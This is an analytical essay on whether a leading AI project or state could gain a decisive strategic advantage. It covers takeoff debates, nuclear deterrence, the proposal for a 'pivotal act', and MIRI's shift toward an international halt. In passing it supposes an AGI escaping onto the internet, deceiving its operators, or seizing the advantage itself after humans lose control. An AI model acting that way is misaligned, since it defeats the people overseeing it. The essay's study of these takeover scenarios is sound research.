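In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly debated on their shared blog whether a leader can get past the first step. Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump inside a single project, driven by the fast improvement loop that Engelbart's team had lacked. He also thought AIs with different designs would have trouble using each other's parts, so rivals would gain as little from the jump as chimpanzees did from the evolution of the human brain.

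Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy. Farming and industry had both made the world economy grow much faster, but neighbours copied these advances, so the places that started first gained only a limited advantage. He thought progress in AI, like progress on Engelbart's tools, would depend on more accumulated knowledge than one team could produce, so teams that shared their knowledge would outgrow those that didn't.

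Events since then have mostly favoured Hanson. Today's systems learned from a vast quantity of human writing and code, and several companies have advanced nearly in step. Ideas spread between them through papers, departing staff and distillation, though the companies don't trade pieces of their models as Hanson imagined. But Yudkowsky's claim was mainly about a later stage, when AI does most of the work of improving AI, and nobody has observed that stage yet. If it makes a leading company much less dependent on outside ideas, the recent close competition is a poor guide to what would follow.

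### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might come to dominate even if takeoff was gradual and widely shared. Following Christiano, he assumed that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

He started from military history, claiming that at several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance against the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster.

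He thought a company could get such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined. It would use all the ideas that others published plus its own secret ones, so it would always have more to work with than anyone else. He expected that leaks would not become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future.

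He imagined the leader's advantage narrowing to six months and compared this with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. That range is too high, because at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo found the more important mistake himself. He had promised readers an improved version, but later added a note saying he had abandoned it because the original argument "made a big mistake". As he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

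Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find ten new ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the rivals find 100 ideas a year and can close the same gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader now needs 300 ideas that its rivals lack.

Whether a leading project can pull far ahead of its rivals depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared projects that rely entirely on their own ideas to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks sharply.

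The table of ratios above can easily be misread in the same way. In the three-month column, the leader's advantage rises from 1.2 to 64 as the doubling time falls, but only if the lead stays at three months. When capability doubles every year, a three-month lead is a quarter of a doubling. If public research then speeds everyone up until capability doubles every half-month, and the leader is still a quarter of a doubling ahead, its lead is about four days and the ratio is still 1.2.

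Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely takeoff is distributed. He still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if somebody could keep it. He also guessed, without giving a calculation for the figure, that one corporation could gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A reader suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would help the leader keep its secrets. Kokotajlo agreed, but didn't know whether this would outweigh the lead's automatic shrinking.

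### Could a lead of months be enough?

The best-known military claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

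Aschenbrenner's figures are consistent for the longer leads. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. At that speed, a three-month lead equals only two and a half years. For three months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as usual, and the leading country would have to put the results into use within those three months. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might not need mass production, because superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's forces or small drone swarms could threaten the opponent's leaders. His claim about months is still much more speculative than his claim about years.

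Winning a battle quickly is also easier than controlling a country. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far more powerful than its opponents. The coalition won quickly in 1991 because it needed only to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, while success in the later Iraq war required Iraqis to accept a new political order. Mateusz thinks an AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage may be possible in principle, but doubts that the United States could build one soon enough to justify the investment.

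Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether an AI race has a finish line. They imagine AI advancing through a series of capability levels. People who favour a race seem to assume that at some level AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone at the level below. But progress may be more continuous, so that an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need to be many levels ahead, which may be hard to achieve if catching up is easier than advancing the frontier.

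This is a good objection to the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins outright, but it does not rule out Aschenbrenner's faster scenario. To be 15 levels ahead, an actor needs a 15-month lead if each level takes a month, but only about three and a half months if each takes a week. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney similarly doubted that one state could gain a decisive advantage in AI, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that fully autonomous AI research is the most plausible way for one of them to pull ahead.

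Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a rapid explosion also makes it more likely that people lose control of AI, in which case no human group has a decisive advantage. This risk is a strong reason for a government not to want an explosion, but it doesn't show that a lead would stay small during one, because the AI itself might end up with the advantage.

### Nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If he is wrong, the leading country could still dominate many others, but not its most important rivals.

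The political scientist James Fearon argues against him in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the larger economy usually won. A nuclear-armed country can destroy cities without defeating the army first. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even enormous economic growth from AI would not by itself remove that danger.

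To escape this situation, the leader needs either a first strike that destroys essentially every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at the same time, and nobody can test the whole operation beforehand. Even if the leader had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of twelve submarines, there would be an 11% chance that at least one survived.

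The defender can make the task harder by adding decoys, moving weapons at random, and physically separating its command systems from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, China or Russia could put missile submarines in large lakes. If missile defence became excellent, a country could deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into enemy cities in advance. Fearon concedes that some of these responses would be costly and dangerous. Keeping bombs hidden in foreign cities, for example, would create serious risks of accidents and theft.

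In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also emphasise the ability to retaliate. The interview summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, considers a first strike that is 95% effective. If the target had 300 warheads (an invented number), 15 would survive, and few leaders would trade 15 of their own cities for victory.

These arguments are weaker when defenders have little time to adapt. As *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out, military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate. A country needs years to build submarines, but automated research might produce a new way to find them in a few weeks. Some countermeasures are quicker, such as dispersing launchers or keeping bombers in the air, and governments can start on the slower ones before any takeoff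 begins. Fearon's case is therefore most convincing for countries that prepare early. Defenders also benefit, however fast research goes, because an attacker can't test a first strike and has to trust an untried plan.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical example of a lead that its holder knew would end. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had its own bomb, and argues that superintelligence would create a similar incentive to act while the lead lasted. The United States held back, partly for ethical and political reasons. It is also unclear that an attack would have worked, since the United States had not yet produced atomic bombs in quantity. A participant in Grace's reading group noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its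 territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a few atomic bombs might not have defeated it.

Nuclear deterrence also has limits. It doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and it works best against threats to a government's survival. A technological leader could outgrow its nuclear-armed rivals without threatening them. Those rivals would keep their territory but might have little influence over what happened elsewhere, including in space.

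### A world government that nobody planned

An AGI project could end up ruling the world without intending to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the ordinary decision about whom an AGI should obey. Assuming alignment works, the developers have to decide what rules govern the system's behaviour and who can interpret and change them. The obvious choice for that role is the project's own board. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the board controls a superintelligence while the rest of the world has nothing comparable.

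At that point, unless others act quickly, the board decides what happens next. It could try to disarm other countries or claim the resources of space. It could also hand power back, for example by releasing the model to everyone, but that would still be the board's decision. The project would have become a de facto world government because of what it could do, even if its founders had wanted only to build a useful product. (Whether the board would really control its own staff and systems is a separate problem.)

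Forethought lists three features of an intelligence explosion that make this outcome more likely: how fast progress is, how long it stays fast, and how far the project can go without relying on outsiders. The last is close to Kokotajlo's question about public and private ideas, but it also covers equipment. A project that designs excellent chips but needs foreign machines to make them also needs the foreign suppliers to cooperate.

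The type of organisation that holds the lead also matters. A private company is the least likely to gain a decisive advantage because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. A government project has no authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for chip production unless it shared the model. A coalition of governments would be harder to pressure, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer potential enemies outside.

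Forethought presents the argument as unfinished and calls some of its examples speculative. They include automating more than 99% of the economy and disarming every other military without bloodshed, which would require solving most of the problems of production and deterrence discussed above. The argument is more useful for showing that a takeover can happen without anyone intending it than for estimating how likely one is. A board could make a series of reasonable decisions about safety, access and security, and only later find that no one else could overrule it.

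### How large are leads now?

Leads among publicly released AI models have been short. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. It also estimated that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months.

A rival that takes first place after seven weeks has matched the leader's public performance within that time. A seven-week lead makes the leader only 1.1 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles once a year, and about 9 times as capable if it doubles every half-month. For a four-month lead, the ratios are 1.3 and 256. These figures are illustrations, because the index is not measured in units that can be doubled. So far, the public record looks much more like Hanson's shared growth than like one project leaving everyone behind.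 Leads of the present size could therefore become decisive only if a takeoff were very fast or reduced the leader's dependence on outside ideas.

The practical gap may be larger or smaller than four months. An open model can match an older leading model on benchmarks and still do worse at long, messy research projects. A country that downloads an open model also needs enough chips to run it. If the leader can run a million copies and the follower only a thousand, the leader could do far more research even if their models are identical.

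Public rankings also record when companies release models, not when they build them. Suppose one company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research and releases it in July. A second company finishes an equally good model in May and releases it in June. The second company appears to be a month ahead, but it is four months behind, and the first has benefited from its model's research since January. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, which came from an unreleased model, show that a company can use a system extensively before outsiders can test it.

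Companies would have the most reason to hold a model back when it was especially good at improving AI, since selling access would help rivals copy it. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at about this point. The first public sign of a long lead might therefore be a pause in releases, which would look much like a company falling behind. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know what the company's internal models could do, how much computing power the company was giving them, and how much of its progress still came from other people's work.

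## The proposal for a single pivotal act

Yudkowsky proposed that a developer far ahead of everyone else in AI should use its AI for one task that keeps anyone else from building a catastrophic system, and for very little else until people have had time to think. Such a task is called a pivotal act.

### What counts as pivotal

The word "pivotal" originally covered disasters as well as successes, so an AI wiping out humanity would have counted as a pivotal event. Researchers often needed a separate name for the beneficial actions, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for those. Arbital now describes pivotal acts as those that decide the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically improve its odds.

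Arbital also marks "pivotal act" as a guarded term, one that people should take particular care not to stretch, because they can have an incentive to do so. Suppose a funder who fears extinction from AI starts offering grants for "AI safety". A researcher who knows how to finish a paper on lorry drivers losing their jobs to self-driving vehicles may argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step is possible, but lorry drivers' jobs are one small influence among many on economic growth. A funder who accepts such arguments will pay for research that academics would have done anyway.

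Arbital tests the definition on an imaginary AI that can only find proofs. Its developers don't trust it, so they let it prove only theorems they have chosen in advance. A program checks each proof and the developers then discard it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This would add a little to a large pool of mathematical knowledge, but leave other developers as free as before to build a dangerous AI. The proof-finding AI would qualify only if somebody thought of a way to get humanity out of danger by learning that a particular theorem was provable. In that case, Arbital adds, it would become a high priority for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts also fail the test, because they leave other developers just as free to build a dangerous AI.

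By contrast, an AI that let its operators scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as programs at 10,000 times normal speed would qualify, even though it would neither solve alignment itself nor stop any other project. In three months of ordinary time, the researchers would have 2,500 years to work on alignment, which would be impossible without the AI.

To count as pivotal, an act must greatly change the odds of a good outcome. In Arbital's version of the card-deck comparison, some aces stand for good superintelligences and others for bad ones. Raising the share of good aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising the chance of a good one from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. With about eight billion people alive, that single percentage point is worth 80 million lives on average, so an act can fall far short of pivotal and still be one of the best things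 anyone has ever done. Arbital concedes that the category would be unnecessary if people could put solid numbers on what each project contributes.

Arbital's list of pivotal acts includes a large increase in human intelligence and, as a borderline case, a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. People often use the term more narrowly, to mean only stopping all other AGI projects, probably because Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a pivotal act is about rival projects.

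### Yudkowsky's argument

He made that argument in a written debate of September 2021 between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and again in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Aligning one AGI does not stop other people from building an unaligned one.
2. The others would not be far behind. In 2021 Yudkowsky described, as a best case, a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors have AGI. In 2022 he wrote that five more actors would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.
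3. If the leading companies all held back, that would only postpone the danger, because chips and algorithms keep improving and weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI.
4. No AI that is safe merely because it is weak could prevent this.
5. So the first careful project has to build an AI strong enough to do one thing that stops the rest, and should pick whichever sufficient act is easiest to align.

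Suppose the first project is safe, and each of the five that follow has a 20% chance of building something that kills everyone. The chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Suppose also that the first project can attempt an act that might end the danger, might kill everyone, and otherwise changes nothing. The attempt improves the odds of survival if success is at least half as likely as disaster. If each later project carries only a 2% risk, the chance of surviving without the act is 90%, and success has to be more than nine times as likely as disaster for the attempt to improve the odds.

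The case for the act therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the other projects are. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task even if it had a slightly less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He would accept that risk because he thinks AGI is nearly certain to kill everyone on the present course.

The first step is open to question. A commenter on a later critique of pivotal acts asked why a safe leading AI could not protect people while other projects continued, for instance by developing vaccines, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements. The commenter withdrew the comment after noticing that a cautious project spends time and money on safety, so less careful ones might overtake it. The question still seems fair to me, since the answer depends on how much easier attack is than defence.

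The fourth step assumes that if a weak AI could do the job, people could probably do it already, and nobody has found a way. That doesn't follow in general, since AlphaFold is weak in Yudkowsky's sense and yet predicted protein shapes far faster than any laboratory could determine them. His better reason is that anyone who tries to stop AGI, unlike someone predicting protein shapes, has opponents of about equal ability who don't want to stop.

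Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficient act is an AI that disables the specialised chips other projects would need worldwide. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses it as a mild overestimate of the power required. It would be needlessly hard to align, because the AI would have to work safely in the open among countless things it must not damage. In 2021 he said he had a more easily aligned act in mind, but he didn't name it because it was also politically unacceptable. Outsiders therefore can't examine the act he prefers.

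### Why one limited task

A task-directed AGI carries out orders of limited scope, whereas an autonomous agent pursues long-term goals using its own judgement. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why the limited system might be easier to align. It can ask its users what they mean, before and during the work. It needs only as much power as the task requires. The task ends, so a well-designed system has no reason to keep gathering resources. Its developers also only have to specify what doing that one task safely means. Explaining to an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything that people value. The article still describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

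Limiting an AI's abilities is also harder than it looks. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, points out that more power is useful for almost any task, so the AI has a reason to acquire it, and that particular skills often follow from more general ones. He compares this to driving, where nobody could build a system that drove red cars well but couldn't drive blue ones. An AI capable of a pivotal act would also have other dangerous abilities, and people's safety would depend on its design.

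Paul Christiano doubted that the limited design gains much. In the discussion of the Arbital page, he argued that an AI that has to ask people for every instruction soon becomes impractical, and that it could usually predict their answers instead. He expected wrong predictions to cause mostly ordinary mistakes, because an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its users would rather not die. Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI might find a plan that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He put the chance that an autonomous agent is much harder to build safely at more than 50%.

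Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a gentler act in the 2021 debate: having AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than a hard engineering task, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo replied that a system trained mainly to understand the world might become much more intelligent than people without pursuing its own goals. AI companies have since moved somewhat toward Ngo's proposal by giving AI a growing share of their research, under supervision, but trusting an AI with the alignment of its successors would be a much larger step.

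The act was one step in a sequence that MIRI (2017) worked out backwards from a good long-run future. To reach that future, people would need a stable period in which to decide what it looks like. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the time in which AGI could destroy everything. Ending it would take new technology, most likely developed with the help of an AGI that did a small set of science and engineering tasks. The AGI should have no more ability than those tasks require, and its developers should understand thoroughly how it works. They would also need tight security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, and enough of a lead to spend time on safety. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions.

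MIRI presented the sequence as the most plausible explanation of a good outcome, if one occurs. The sequence could still be improbable, and extra effort may help more on a less likely route to success.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, made one of the fullest cases against the proposal in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them probably would. But he rejected the conclusion that the first group with a safe AGI should shut down the others by force. He used "force" to mean anything that violates property or the norms of public communication, from hacking to threats, even if nobody gets hurt. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported shutting down other projects this way, and more who joked about it in ways that could frighten outsiders.

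In his view, much of the harm would come from the intention alone, years before anybody had an AGI. The project would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. These employees would struggle to work in good faith with other institutions, which would keep their distance in return. As the project grew and staff turned over, new employees with more conventional opinions would start to look like possible traitors, and colleagues would stop trusting each other. If the team obtained a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it immediately, before competitors could shut the project down or defend themselves.

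Competitors would hear of the plan from departing staff, among others. They would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, since an attack on hardware might go wrong. Critch expected them to hurry and take more risks, partly to keep some control over the future and partly to put their own ideas about safety into practice.

In the earlier example, suppose this fear raises each rival's risk from 20% to 25%. The chance that none of the five causes a catastrophe then falls from 33% to 24%. Even if the project had no risk of causing a disaster itself, it would need about a 12% chance of carrying out the act to offset the risk added by planning it.

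Those numbers are invented, and Critch offered no measurements either. His claims about hiring and trust are plausible predictions. They are a particular problem for MIRI's 2017 sequence, because a project whose members distrust each other is unlikely to have good security or trustworthy leadership.

Critch also thought the argument for a pivotal act rested on a hidden premise that the team with the AGI must do everything itself. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to neutral, influential people who had not believed in them, and they can help bring about regulation. He did not want to leave everything to governments, but he saw many options that don't require one company to do all the work and make all the judgements.

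Finally, he distinguished between humanity having an emergency capability and a developer holding it. He favoured building a way to shut down hardware without explosives, for use if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely, but he opposed AGI developers planning to build it themselves. Invading other people's property is dangerous whoever does it, and an AGI that planned or carried out the invasion might be deceiving its operators. Similarly, most people want their country to have an army but would not want a software company to have one.

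### A pivotal outcome reached by many institutions

Two months later, Critch described an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He still thought humanity needed to change course, but not through the act of a single person, institution or AI. In his example, the internet becomes far more secure and includes a network of devices that can physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but what he calls a pivotal process if several countries and companies reached the same outcome by each designing, building or installing a part of it.

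He considered the process safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also considered it easier, since nobody would alarm others by trying to transform the world alone, and no laboratory would have to be staffed by people prepared to attack their neighbours. He did not claim that humanity would manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked about destroying chips to be frank about how frightening any sufficient act would be. His questions are reasonable, but the same complaint applies to his own preferred act, which he had declined to name. Other readers pointed out that a system able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complex, so a clever AI might hack it. A false alarm could also lead to an attack on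 equipment in another country. Critch had set aside whether his example would be enough, so it shows that many parties can bring about a large change, but not that this change would work.

Another reply is that institutions may not be persuadable in time. A commenter on Critch's first essay said that supporters of a pivotal act were much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions, and denied that they were committing a fallacy. The commenter argued that telling someone worried about extinction that this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help when most organisations don't share the worry, because "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter saw a trade-off between technical ability and political power, in which a team with unlimited amounts of either would need none of the other. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and Critch welcomed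 this framing.

Defenders of the term add that pivotal acts need not be unilateral. A long enough international moratorium would qualify, and limited AI systems could help sustain it, for example by improving computer security. They are right about the definition, but the point helps less in practice if the moratorium depends on an AI so powerful that its use would surprise most governments.

Some people would rather drop the idea of a decisive act and rely on many protective measures. A nuclear power station is safe mainly because engineers have added many layers of protection, not because someone is ready to rescue it. The usual reply is that many helpful measures together may still never end the danger, since new AI projects keep starting. It is hard to tell in advance whether the measures would be enough, which is also a weakness of Critch's process.

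### How much time the act would buy, and who would use it

Even a successful act might not gain much time. If someone destroyed the world's most advanced chip factories, others could rebuild them within a generation or find algorithms that ran on older hardware. Designers might also make chips that an enforcement system failed to recognise. A project powerful enough to stop everyone once could presumably do it again, but it would then be exercising a form of government, because it would have to monitor the world indefinitely.

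The value of a delay depends on how quickly researchers make progress during it. If they have a 3% chance each year of solving alignment, a ten-year delay gives them a 26% chance of succeeding, and a fifty-year delay gives them 78%. A short delay is enough only if they already have a plan they can complete in that time.

Pressure to move quickly can also come from inside the project. Even after it has stopped all its rivals, the people in charge may hurry because a more ambitious AI might save patients who are dying, or because colleagues disagree about what to do next and each wants to settle it. They might then launch a more powerful system whose goals contain a flaw that nobody has had time to notice.

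In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, then running MIRI, addressed what gives a few people the right to carry out a pivotal act. He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration, but wrote that without one, preventing a catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He also doubted that designing the future by committee would go well.

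But he thought those who act should protect the future and let it develop on its own terms, without locking in their own values or the moral opinions of any company, government or nation, or even of humanity today. He gave the example of the Romans, whose morals would still govern everyone if they had been able to fix them permanently. The 2017 sequence includes its stable period for the same reason.

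Soares's principle is good, but it depends on the restraint of the people it applies to. Arbital concedes that the users of an obedient AI face temptation for as long as they have it, while the builders of an autonomous one face it mainly during development. Even a group that followed the principle would have to decide who may build AI in the meantime, how to enforce that, and when to give up control.

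### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI has since stopped putting its main effort into this plan. In 2020 it said that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2023 it changed its priorities. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it did so because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

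MIRI now aims first for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. It still does some technical research, but gives it lower priority than policy and communication. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote more bluntly that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that MIRI believed nothing less would be enough.

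In 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares still wanted a global ban, though they did not necessarily expect to get one. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a staff member said the organization wanted the freedom to try unusual things that each had a small chance of working (MIRI 2025).

MIRI's goal is the same as in 2017. Its 2024 strategy update described "a new megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period", and a long enough halt would be a pivotal act under Arbital's definition. MIRI also still believes that one safe project would not protect the world from the others. It has largely given up hope that a careful project could align a powerful AI before a careless project built one. It has also moved closer to Critch's position, since a treaty involves many governments and doesn't require any AGI developer to attack anyone.

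The turn toward a government-enforced stop is harder to reconcile with the claim that only a powerful AI could perform a pivotal act. *AGI Ruin* allowed that a complete worldwide stop to progress in chips and algorithms would remove the time limit, but did not treat it as a real option. If governments can agree on such a stop and enforce it, people can perform a pivotal act without an AGI, and nobody needs to build one to protect the world from other AGIs. If they can't, the old argument for using an AGI still stands, but the people who made it no longer expect anyone to align the AGI in time.

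A halt also needs a way to end. Yudkowsky and Soares favour speeding up the enhancement of human intelligence as well as stopping AI, and when MIRI (2024) published its new strategy, a reader asked how to divide effort between the two. Under that plan, enhanced human intelligence replaces AI as the capability to build first.

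## How the argument is used to justify investment in AI

While MIRI was giving up on building AI first, companies and governments were investing more in AI than ever. Their leaders give four main reasons for the spending: AI will speed up science, earn investors a return, help make later AI safe, and put a country or alliance ahead of its rivals. These reasons rely on different premises, so evidence for one may not support another.

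### Science: DeepMind's two-step plan

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, still defends the plan he took to investors in 2010. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled that the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The investors were confused, but he meant it literally. The first step was to build AGI, and the second was to apply it, mainly to science and medicine. He had found too many big questions to answer in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help experts in every field answer theirs faster.

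Hassabis's plan applies the argument for building a capability first to a single career. The argument requires a capability that someone can build, that serves many goals, and that achieves them sooner than direct work would. Hassabis thinks the plan has, in broad outline, gone "unbelievably well". He expects AGI in about 2030 and says he would be much more worried about climate, energy and disease if AI were not on the way.

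Hassabis's best evidence is AlphaFold. In about 50 years of laboratory work, biologists had determined only about 150,000 protein structures, far fewer than AlphaFold has predicted. DeepMind released the predictions for free, and Hassabis says that three million researchers in 190 countries now use the system. He chose the problem because solving it would make many others easier to solve, so AlphaFold was a small pivotal capability within biology. General AI research also helped to produce it. The team began work straight after its Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and reused some of AlphaGo's ideas about searching an enormous space of possibilities.

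All this supports the premise that AI can serve many goals. It is much weaker support for building AGI first, because AlphaFold is a specialised system and arrived without AGI. Hassabis says he would have preferred researchers to develop AGI more slowly, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might then have come ten years later, but researchers would have produced specialised systems to cure diseases in the meantime. He blames the success of chatbots for turning the field into a commercial race.

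AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had already worked out. If biologists had spent their money on computers in the 1970s and waited for AI, AlphaFold would have had almost nothing to learn from.

The medical results are still to come. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) reports that Hassabis said in February that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, had about 17 drug programmes. Some cancer drugs were in pre-clinical testing, and he hoped to move towards human trials by the end of the year. He said it takes an average of ten years to get from finding a target for a disease to selling a drug, with a success rate of about 10%.

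Even if drugs were designed faster, trials would still be a bottleneck, so a better success rate could matter more. If 20% of drugs worked instead of 10%, companies would need half as many trials for each drug that works. Isomorphic can't show that its drugs fail less often until people have taken them. Hassabis seems impatient. He says there should be 20 AlphaFolds by now, and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and do it.

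The plan offers little support for the last two premises, a survivable transition and an acceptable holder. Hassabis worries about both. He wants regulation that can keep up with the technology and says the benefits must reach everyone, but he admits that nobody has worked out how.

### Profit: asking the AI for a business plan

At a 2019 event, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how his company would make money. Brian Merchant quotes the reply in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. Altman said that OpenAI had never had revenue and had no idea how it might get any. It had made investors "a soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said they could laugh, but he believed this would happen. The financial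 columnist Matt Levine was still quoting the exchange in 2025, in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*.

Under this argument, profit is another goal that can wait until the capability exists. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reported that Altman expected to need far more than the $1 billion Microsoft had just invested. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, thought the fundraising made sense for people who found near-term AGI plausible, because a laboratory without money for hardware and staff would lose its influence over the field. In 2024, Altman told students at Stanford that somebody more business-minded at OpenAI was probably worrying about its spending, but he wasn't (Fortune, 2024).

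The argument justifies investment only if the developer keeps a good part of the capability's value, a condition that doesn't apply to its scientific use. If AGI added $10 trillion a year to the world economy, a developer without rivals might keep a tenth of that, or $1 trillion. If five developers sold nearly identical systems, and competition cut their combined share to 1%, each would get $20 billion, a fiftieth as much. The public would do at least as well as with a single developer.

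Altman recognised this possibility in his 2025 post *Three Observations*, where he suggested that AI might turn out like the transistor, whose gains have spread so widely that people hardly think about transistor companies. That May, OpenAI said it wanted to drop its cap on investors' returns because the cap had made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did with many strong AGI companies. One commenter in the forum discussion *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), which quotes this passage, points out that OpenAI had reason to say this whatever its leaders believed, since removing the cap made fundraising easier.

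*Three Observations* also gives an economic argument for spending ever more:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year.
3. The social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially", so Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

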